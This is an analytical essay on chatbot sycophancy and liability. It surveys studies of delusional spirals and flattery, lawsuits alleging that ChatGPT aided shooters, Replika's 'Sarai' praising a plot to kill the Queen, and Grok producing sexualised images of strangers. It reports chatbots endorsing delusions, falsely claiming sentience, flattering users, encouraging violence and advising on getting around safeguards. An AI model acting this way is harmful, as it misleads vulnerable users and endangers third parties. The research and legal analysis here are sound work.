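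Outsiders can sometimes force an interruption in a user's conversations with a model. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had driven a man's delusions, and a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. She could go to court because she knew about the danger, whereas Adams, according to her estate, did not know that ChatGPT was telling her son she was a threat.

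## Chat-log studies and experiments on who escalates a conversation

OpenAI could argue that its product is mostly harmless and that Stein-Erik Soelberg drew unusually bad replies from it. Testing that argument requires evidence about other users. Since 2025, researchers have collected whole chat histories from people who became deluded, run experiments on volunteers, and worked out mathematically how a chatbot could lead even a careful reasoner to false beliefs.

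### An echo or a loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Technological folie à deux* that a user and a chatbot reinforce each other. A person looks for support for a belief, and a chatbot trained to please supplies it. The person then states the belief with more confidence, which shapes the chatbot's next reply. The paper compares this loop to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Another possibility is that the chatbot only echoes a user whose illness would have taken the same course without it.

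One experiment simulated 300 conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The simulated user was instructed to be more or less paranoid and began by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model scored every message for paranoia. The user's score predicted the chatbot's next score (with a coefficient of 0.45), and the chatbot's score predicted the user's (0.37). But no human took part, so the second finding concerns how GPT-4o-mini imitates a paranoid person. Some of the chatbots were also instructed to behave badly.

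*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to calling these cases folie à deux. In the classic diagnosis, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close who does not have psychosis. A chatbot has no illness to pass on, and the user may be more than gullible, so the term fits only figuratively. The paper adds that nobody knows what most people in the reported cases are suffering from. Both points are fair, but researchers can test whether the user and chatbot influence each other without deciding what to call it.

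### What nineteen users and their chatbots wrote

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people's 4,761 conversations with chatbots. Some of these people answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. The researchers created 28 codes for the content of messages, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming that the chatbot is sentient. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to code each message, with the three messages before it as context.

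The researchers checked the software's coding on a sample of 560 and agreed with it 78 per cent of the time. But among messages picked at random, the software applied a code about twice as often as the human raters did, so its percentages may well be too high.

The study counted delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of users' messages. Chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5 per cent of their own messages, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 per cent. The summaries of the 19 cases give some idea of who started the escalation, which these totals don't show. One user came to believe they had found a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality and received invented physics. A third, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in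 love after it wrote love letters.

In another case, a user who believed a chatbot was sentient showed it articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted this belief, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence. The user was sensible to check the belief, but made the mistake of relying on the chatbot to judge evidence about itself.

When a user mentions suicide or violence, the user has clearly introduced the subject in that exchange, and the question is how the chatbot responded. The researchers read every message that the software had flagged for either, and confirmed 69 with suicidal thoughts and 82 with violent ones. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 per cent. They discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of the violent cases. The paper's introduction and a chart say they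 encouraged it in a third of cases, but the text says 17 per cent. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it is almost the same as the figure for discouraging violence. Even 17 per cent would be alarming, and it makes the claim that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's suspicions easier to believe.

These logs cannot be used to estimate how common such conversations are, since the participants came forward because they felt harmed and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Where the files identified the model, 81 per cent of the messages involved GPT-4o and most of the rest involved GPT-5, so the figures are a better guide to the products in the early lawsuits than to those on sale in late 2026.

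### Whose influence lasts longer

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same messages to ask which side was driving the other. They reduced each message to a yes or no: either it endorsed a delusion or it did not. Then they estimated how far a "yes" raised the odds of later ones. In their model, the influence of a message after *t* turns is

β × e^(−λt)

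where β is its initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. The influences of all earlier messages add up. The scale is logarithmic, so adding about 0.7 doubles the odds that the next message endorses a delusion.

| Influence of | Initial strength (β) | Turns until it halves | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
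| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. After about two turns, a chatbot's message had more influence on the user than a user's message had on the chatbot. The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, which makes sense because it receives its own earlier replies as input. On this evidence, users cause sudden increases in delusional content, which chatbots then sustain.

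This complicates the usual complaint about sycophancy, since a purely sycophantic chatbot would drop a delusion as soon as the user did. Mehta and colleagues found behavior closer to persistence, which fits the exchange in which Soelberg "kept resisting", but a chatbot can repeat itself without having a plan.

To test the echo theory, the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, which then fitted the data significantly worse. The chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would say next, beyond what the user's own history could predict. This is evidence of influence, but not proof. A man who is becoming ill might only hint at his suspicions before the chatbot spells them out. He might have stated them himself an hour later, but in the log the chatbot would appear to have led him to them. The labelling could also exaggerate the pattern, because software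 that reads three earlier messages for context may be more likely to label the fourth as delusional.

Nobody knows how these 19 people would have fared without a chatbot. To find out by experiment, the researchers would have to try to make people deluded, which they rightly rule out.

These numbers also don't determine how to divide blame. The chatbot's large influence on its own later messages matters morally because a company built and released it, and how much it matters depends on what the company knew. The user's strong but brief influence doesn't determine how much they are to blame either, since a person in psychosis can start something without being able to judge it.

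### What flattery does to people who are not deluded

Researchers can ethically run experiments on milder harms. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where other members had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in a separate set of statements about deceiving people, breaking the law and other harmful conduct.

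In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone who had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered no, calling the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read one reply that either took their side or agreed with the human verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

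In the imagined quarrels, participants who got the sycophantic version thought themselves more in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28 and 21 per cent. In the live chats, the differences were 25 and 10 per cent. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the differences must come from the replies and not from the kind of person who seeks out flattery. This is the best evidence that a chatbot's agreement changes what users think, and it comes from people who showed no sign of delusion.

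The experiments also suggest why users might not notice flattery. In one, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference, so telling users they are talking to an AI is unlikely to protect them from flattery. Participants who thought the adviser objective were affected more. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that people in the live chats rated the sycophantic model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. Someone who thinks they are getting excellent, impartial advice has little reason to look for bias.

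The comparison is weaker because there was no group without a chatbot. In the imagined quarrels, participants who were not flattered got a reply telling them they were wrong, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them prouder. The conflicts were also fairly minor, and the researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so participants who felt less like apologising then may still have apologised later.

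### How a rational user can drift into a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from what a sycophantic chatbot tells her, and found that she can still end up nearly certain of something false.

In a hypothetical example, a woman starts out 50 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, though they are safe. In each round she voices an opinion with a probability that matches her confidence in it, so at 60 per cent confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she says so six times out of ten. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points the wrong way. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly, while a sycophantic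 chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making it up if necessary.

She revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard way to adjust a probability in light of new evidence:

new odds of danger = old odds × P(reply if dangerous) / P(reply if safe)

At first she assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each alarming reply multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one alarming reply makes her 60 per cent sure (1.5 to 1) and a second makes her 69 per cent sure (2.25 to 1). A reassuring reply divides the odds by 1.5. Once she has received twelve more alarming replies than reassuring ones, she is over 99 per cent sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

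With an impartial chatbot this almost never happens, because only 40 per cent of the replies are alarming. If half the replies are sycophantic, the chance that the next reply is alarming is 45 per cent when the user is undecided, 50 per cent after one alarming reply and about 55 per cent after two. Two alarming replies can occur by chance, and after them the conversation tends to move her further from the truth, even though the chatbot has no aim of convincing her of anything.

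The study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users spiralled into the false belief. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Stopping the chatbot from making things up helped but did not solve the problem, because its replies could still include some facts and omit others. For instance, it could report a child's severe allergic reaction and leave out a study that found no link between vaccines and autism.

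The user was then warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She wasn't told how often, so she had to estimate this from its replies while also judging the evidence. Spirals became much rarer after the warning. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, but not at higher rates, because she noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. A warned user was worse off with a chatbot that told only selected truths than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

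Real users seem to have had the same trouble. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling. If even a perfect reasoner who has been warned can be fooled, being fooled is weak evidence that a user was careless. This weakens a company's case if it relies on a general notice that its chatbot can make errors.

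Still, the model slightly understates how much responsibility a real user can have. The unwarned woman reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that the chatbot is impartial, which a more careful person might question. More importantly, everything she learns about vaccines comes from the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues treat her performance as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but a real person can also ask a doctor. The result therefore excuses an isolated user more than one who could ask other people but doesn't. The excuse becomes stronger again if the chatbot has been discouraging the user from talking to anyone else, as the Raines allege.

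### What a company could have known

Companies can see far more conversations than outside researchers can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic, the AI company that both develops and deploys Claude. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

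About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have some 76,000 of them. In the worst examples, which resemble Soelberg's chats, users took technical glitches and coincidences as signs of a plot, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

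The researchers also looked at what each side did in about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Users most often asked for validation and built on what they got, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Claude most often agreed with users, and it seldom invented facts. These findings support both OpenAI's likely argument that users bring the ideas and the families' argument that the model makes them worse. The proportions are rough because a model counted these behaviors from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

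The study's first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so its findings do not apply to people who set out to produce something harmful. The study also treated each conversation separately, a method that would have missed much of the change over the seven months Adam Raine used ChatGPT.

A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could easily have missed the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave more thumbs-up than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave lower ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, which suggests that users complain about a harm only once they recognise it. The researchers also used Anthropic's preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the best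 of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite harmful ones, and the share of harmful replies barely changed.

High ratings are a poor excuse for a developer, though, because the danger of relying on them was public. Sharma and colleagues note that research from 2023 had already linked training on human ratings to sycophancy. Some philosophers think general foresight is enough for blame, and any large developer had that foresight before Sewell Setzer died in February 2024. It is much harder to show that a developer foresaw delusions or violence. The paper on *folie à deux* came out in July 2025, a few weeks before Soelberg killed his mother and several months after Adam Raine died, and the chat-log studies came out later still. Those studies can show that a pattern existed, but families will need internal documents to prove that a company knew of it in time.

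It is also harder to spot a conversation that is going wrong than to know that some do. The software used by Moore and colleagues flagged 133 messages for violent thoughts, but people who read them found that 51 were false alarms. Closing an account at every flag would therefore punish many harmless users. A person reading the flagged messages would catch most of these errors, but users would lose some privacy.

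Testing before release avoids that problem, but tests with a single message miss escalation, and longer tests usually rely on simulated users, who behave only as the testers imagine people do. Mehta and colleagues recommend replaying real conversations that went wrong and checking whether a model can recover after giving a bad reply. If a chatbot's own earlier replies do most to keep a delusion going, the model's ability to recover matters most, because a user in the middle of a delusion cannot steer the conversation back.

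## Users who attack others: complicity and the duty to warn

Some users ask a chatbot to help them commit violence. On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded several people. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there. According to Fortune (2026), they say ChatGPT advised him on where and when the most people would be at risk, and on what gun and ammunition to use.

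Stein-Erik Soelberg and ChatGPT built up an imaginary plot between them, whether or not that counts as acting together. If the allegations are true, Ikner was planning a real attack, and ChatGPT answered questions that helped him. His case resembles older cases about people who help a wrongdoer, such as a friend who lends a burglar a ladder.

### What the widow and the state allege

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Florida in May 2026. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person when one knows or should know that they are likely to hurt somebody with it; the usual example is lending a car to someone who is drunk.

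The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) repeats some of her evidence. Ikner allegedly talked to ChatGPT about Hitler, political violence and the Oklahoma City bombing. ChatGPT answered when he asked how many deaths would make a school shooting national news and when the student union was busiest. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at his university. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun.

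Some of these questions are ordinary on their own. A new student might ask when the student union is busy, and a new gun owner might ask how the gun works. A person or a program can see the danger only by reading the questions together.

Joshi said in a statement that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both claims about what OpenAI could foresee could be true, because Joshi means an attack by some user, not this particular attack. Joshi has also argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motion had been reported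 by early December 2026.

OpenAI's argument about warning answers her complaint that nobody raised the alarm, but not her complaint that ChatGPT helped. A person with no duty to report a stranger's plans can still have a duty not to help carry them out. Judge Conway's ruling on duty in Sewell Setzer's case, also under Florida law, did not require foresight of the particular victim. The ruling is not binding here, but it is a reason to doubt that ignorance of Ikner's plan is a complete answer.

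Florida filed its own suit on 1 June 2026, the first by a state against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged failings, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The complaint accuses the company of having "aided and abetted" mass shooters. But its first six counts are much easier to prove than that: four claims of unfair or deceptive trade practices, one of negligence and one of gross negligence. Florida's trade-practices law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company *should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state therefore does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about Ikner.

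However, the deception claims do not fit the shooting well. They concern people who believed OpenAI's advertising, and Morales and Chabba did not die because they trusted an advertisement. A federal judge has sent the suit back to the Florida state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state's attorney general also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, according to CyberScoop.

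### Two other attackers

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika, exchanging more than 5,000 messages with it. The chatbot replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and called it wise when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen.

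Chail admitted an offence under the Treason Act 1842, and in October 2023 a judge gave him a nine-year sentence, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic but found that he had thought about killing before that. Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, and before he began talking to Sarai he had applied for security jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He seems to have formed the plan himself and received approval for it from the chatbot.

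The other attack took place in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). (Florida's complaint gives nine deaths instead of eight, perhaps because it includes hers.)

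In this case, OpenAI flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to alert the police, and the company decided not to, according to press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She then opened a second account. The government of British Columbia, which sued in September, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports. Altman has written that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not notify them.

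The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device a user had made, suggested improvements, and advised her on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI says the claimants quote the chats selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that after a series of cautious replies in autumn 2025, she complained about the new version, said she would use another AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent.

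Those numbers are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, and the fall in her use suggests that ChatGPT contributed less in her last months. But 1,800 refusals to one person are also a warning sign, so the numbers help OpenAI less than they first seem to. The account of her leaving shows the limits of refusing or banning a dangerous user. She could take her plans to another chatbot, whereas a call to the police might have addressed the danger itself.

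### What makes a helper complicit

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a detailed account of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main examples is the refugee camps that followed the Rwandan genocide. Aid workers there fed hungry families, knowing that the killers who controlled the camps would take some of the food. The aid workers did not share the killers' aims, but they contributed to the killers' actions. Lepora and Goodin hold that this contribution counts against providing the aid, though providing it may still have been right.

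Their account of how blameworthy a helper is comes down to roughly this:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, but it shows how the factors combine. "Responsibility" covers how freely the helper acted and what the helper knew or should have known. If responsibility is zero, the helper bears no blame. A helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose can still be seriously to blame, because the first half of the formula doesn't depend on shared purpose.

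How much a helper contributed depends on how essential the help was. Help is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it. It is potentially essential if the wrongdoer would have needed it in some of the ways events might plausibly have gone, and the more of those ways there are, the more central the help is.

By this test, ChatGPT's alleged answers to Ikner contributed different amounts. The answer about when the student union was busy added little, because Ikner was a student and could have seen that for himself. Instructions for a handgun are also easy to find, but that answer may have added more, because a man who needs them minutes before an attack may not have time to look elsewhere. A common defence is that the information was available online. That reduces the contribution but doesn't eliminate it, just as a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer intent on murder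 isn't innocent because the customer could have bought one across the road.

Approval is harder to assess than information. Chail already had a motive, but a lonely man may give up a plan that nobody admires, so Sarai's praise was at least potentially essential. Advice on covering up a killing, by contrast, contributes to the killing only if the killer has it, or counts on it, beforehand. Florida also accuses ChatGPT of aiding the killing of two University of South Florida students, partly because it advised the suspect on disposing of bodies.

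A developer contributes by building a model that gives this kind of help or praise, while a deployer contributes by giving the model an admiring persona and letting the user keep access to the account. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in the Tumbler Ridge case, and its most important contribution as deployer may have been the second account.

Deployers and developers differ most in what they know. A deployer holds the conversations and can look for users who keep returning to the same violent subject, while a developer that only rents out its model may never see those conversations. Lepora and Goodin count what a helper *should* have known, so a deployer that never looks is not automatically excused. Still, having Ikner's conversations on a server is morally very different from having employees read Van Rootselaar's and argue about them.

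No evidence suggests that any of the companies wanted anybody to die. Sarai's replies read as if it shared Chail's purpose, but Luka, the company behind Replika, wanted to provide an agreeable companion and make money from it. So only the first half of the formula applies. On the facts alleged, OpenAI's complicity is greatest in the Tumbler Ridge case, if ChatGPT gave useful help after the ban and a careful company would have recognised the banned user when she came back. No jury has considered either point.

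### When the law treats help as a wrong

American courts are stricter about what counts as aiding. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a leading case, a woman kept the accounts for her partner's burglary business, and he killed a doctor who came home during a burglary. She knew nothing of the killing, but a federal appeals court held her liable for it because she knew she was helping a criminal enterprise and violence was a foreseeable result.

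The US Supreme Court built on that case in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The court unanimously rejected the claim. Liability for aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and a court weighs knowledge and assistance together, so more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The platforms had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had failed to remove it. The court reasoned that failing to stop a wrong is not aiding it unless there was a separate duty to act.

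The decision interprets a federal terrorism law, but it draws on ordinary tort law, so other courts are likely to consult it. OpenAI can argue that, like Twitter, it offers everyone the same service. But Twitter carried messages the Islamic State had written, while ChatGPT composed answers to Ikner's questions. ChatGPT's assistance was therefore more direct than Twitter's, as were the services that Google allegedly tailored to Character.AI.

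Joshi's position is weakest on the question of knowledge. If nobody at OpenAI knew what Ikner was doing, it is hard to call the company's participation conscious. The Tumbler Ridge families have better evidence that OpenAI knew something, but the company responded by closing the shooter's account, which is the opposite of assisting her. The families would have to show that OpenAI knew she had returned or deliberately avoided finding out. Aiding therefore fits both shootings poorly, and negligence fits them better.

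The First Amendment would not protect a company that set out to help murderers. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the publisher of a manual for contract killers conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had meant to assist criminals. A federal appeals court let the families of three victims sue. OpenAI has conceded no such intent, so *Rice* is of limited help to Joshi.

### From therapists to chatbots

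Before Joshi sued, Ayanian predicted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that negligence claims of this sort would probably be decided on causation. OpenAI has put much of its effort into the earlier question of whether it owed the victims any duty. American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime, and the best-known exception comes from a case about a therapist.

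In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The duty comes from the therapist's special relationship with the patient.

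In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. This argument became public on 7 December 2026, in a less redacted version of a motion OpenAI had filed weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI had already argued in September that the cases belong in Canada (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

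The identifiable-victim requirement helps OpenAI considerably. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The California Supreme Court refused to hold the county liable for not warning people, because he had threatened no particular child. Other states differ. In 1991 a Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* at all, partly because psychiatrists are bad at predicting violence, although the state has since required them to report certain specific threats to the police. Washington's Supreme Court held in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) that a mental health professional's duty can extend to any foreseeable victim, named or not.

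*Thompson* makes more sense for warnings to victims than for calls to the police. Warning every parent in a town that somebody might attack a child would achieve little, but the police can visit a would-be gunman's home and ask about guns without knowing which student he has in mind.

The comparison with therapists has other weaknesses. A therapist has training, meets the patient and has a few dozen cases. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and may not know their names or where they live, but it can read every word they write and can cut off the service. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, according to the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, and it kept recommending professional help. OpenAI can hardly say that it had no sign of her distress, though this doesn't make ChatGPT her therapist.

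### Whether scanning creates a duty

A person with no duty to help can take one on by starting to help. For example, someone who pulls a drowning man halfway to shore may not simply let go. In general, a person who undertakes to protect others is liable for carelessness only if it made the danger worse, if they had taken over somebody else's duty, or if people relied on the protection.

Scanning a conversation does not by itself make the user more dangerous, and the students of Tumbler Ridge had never heard of OpenAI's filters. The argument that people relied on OpenAI's monitoring is stronger for later attacks. In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI said publicly that human reviewers might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. A parent or teacher who read this could reasonably assume that someone was monitoring conversations. A court might still want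 proof that a particular person took fewer precautions because of the statement.

A duty that depended entirely on scanning would also reward companies for not scanning, as the Raines' case showed. *Tarasoff* avoids this problem by covering dangers that a therapist *should* have recognised. Courts could likewise ask whether a careful deployer of a general chatbot would look for signs of planned violence. Most large deployers already do, so the answer may well be yes. But this test is harder to apply to companies that run chatbots, because they are still developing the kind of professional standards that a court can consult for therapists.

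The case for a duty is much clearer once a trained employee has read the conversations and concluded that the user is seriously dangerous. The company then has the kind of knowledge that mattered in *Tarasoff*, and a phone call takes little effort. Requiring an imminent threat seems too strict, because Poddar waited about two months and Van Rootselaar about eight. A rule designed for bomb threats will miss people who rehearse an attack over a long period, the people a chatbot's records are most likely to reveal.

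### False alarms and privacy

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent filter would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that one ChatGPT user in a million is planning an attack in a given week, or 900 people out of 900 million. Suppose also that the filter catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag about 891 attackers and 900,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and missed no attackers, the police would still hear about ten innocent people for every attacker. Attackers are probably rarer than this, which would make the ratio worse. The innocent people would include crime novelists, frightened victims of violence and people with intrusive thoughts, and a visit from armed police can end in a death.

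This is a decisive argument against reporting everything a filter flags. It is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where employees had already singled out one account and discussed it. But hindsight makes those who wanted to call the police look right. To judge whether the decision not to call was careless, a court would need to know how many similar accounts the staff had debated and what became of those users.

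A duty to warn also reduces privacy, which may affect safety. Dissenting in *Tarasoff*, Justice William Clark warned that people who fear exposure will avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, so the duty could lead to more violence. There is some evidence for this: the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and found in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn were associated with about 5 per cent more homicides. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, but it is a good reason not to assume that a broader duty saves lives. Chatbot users can switch providers even more easily than patients can, and some would move to models that run on their own computers, where nobody monitors them.

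A narrow duty would reduce these drawbacks. Very few users would ever come to a reviewer's attention, and OpenAI already gives itself permission to contact the police. American law allows it too. The Stored Communications Act restricts what online services may reveal about their users' messages, but it may not apply to chatbots, and it has an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. In December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT, though her ruling concerned whether to keep Van Rootselaar's chats secret after Van Rootselaar's death, not whether OpenAI may report a living user.

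### Why the attacker remains fully to blame

One objection to blaming OpenAI is that doing so may seem to let a gunman say that a chatbot made him do it. According to IT之家, OpenAI's position is that it should not be legally responsible for what its users do. The objection has some moral appeal, since Morales and Chabba died because somebody chose to shoot them.

But blame depends on each party's own control and knowledge. A man who plans a massacre, understands what he is doing and could stop is fully to blame for it, whatever an OpenAI employee knew or failed to find out. The company's blame still depends on what it knew and how it built its product. The objection works only if there is a fixed amount of blame for each death, so that blaming the company reduces the gunman's share.

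Criminal courts reject that idea in practice. After Ethan Crumbley murdered four students at a Michigan high school in 2021, a judge sentenced him to life without parole. Juries later convicted both of his parents of involuntary manslaughter for failing to secure the gun and ignoring signs of what he might do. Their convictions did not shorten his sentence. Joshi can likewise agree that the gunman alone is responsible for his decision to kill, because she is suing OpenAI over the company's own decisions.

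An attacker's condition can still reduce his blame. Chail's psychosis reduced his, and would have done so even if he had confided in a diary instead of a chatbot. If a chatbot makes a user's psychosis worse, the user can be less to blame because he understood less, and the company can be more to blame because it did more harm. These changes have separate causes, so blame does not pass from the user to the company.

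## Grok's sexualised images: when the user asks for the harm

Around New Year 2026, many people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress strangers in photos. Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok, and the same corporate group runs X. A user could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask it to alter the image, and Grok would post the result as a public reply.

The Florida gunman allegedly got help from ChatGPT over many questions. Grok users needed only one or two requests to get sexualised images, so there was hardly any escalation. They stated their aim at the start and were not harmed themselves. The victims were the people in the photographs, who often learned of a request only when they saw the result. The user and Grok still co-authored the pictures, because the user supplied the idea and Grok drew the body.

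### What Grok published

Paying subscribers could tag Grok in this way from December 2024, and xAI opened image generation to all X users a year later, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Four people are now suing xAI in San José under pseudonyms. One woman says she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on 2 January and found an altered version from Grok the next day. Another counted at least six altered images within two days, and a man found two. A fourth plaintiff says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child, which nobody shared on X.

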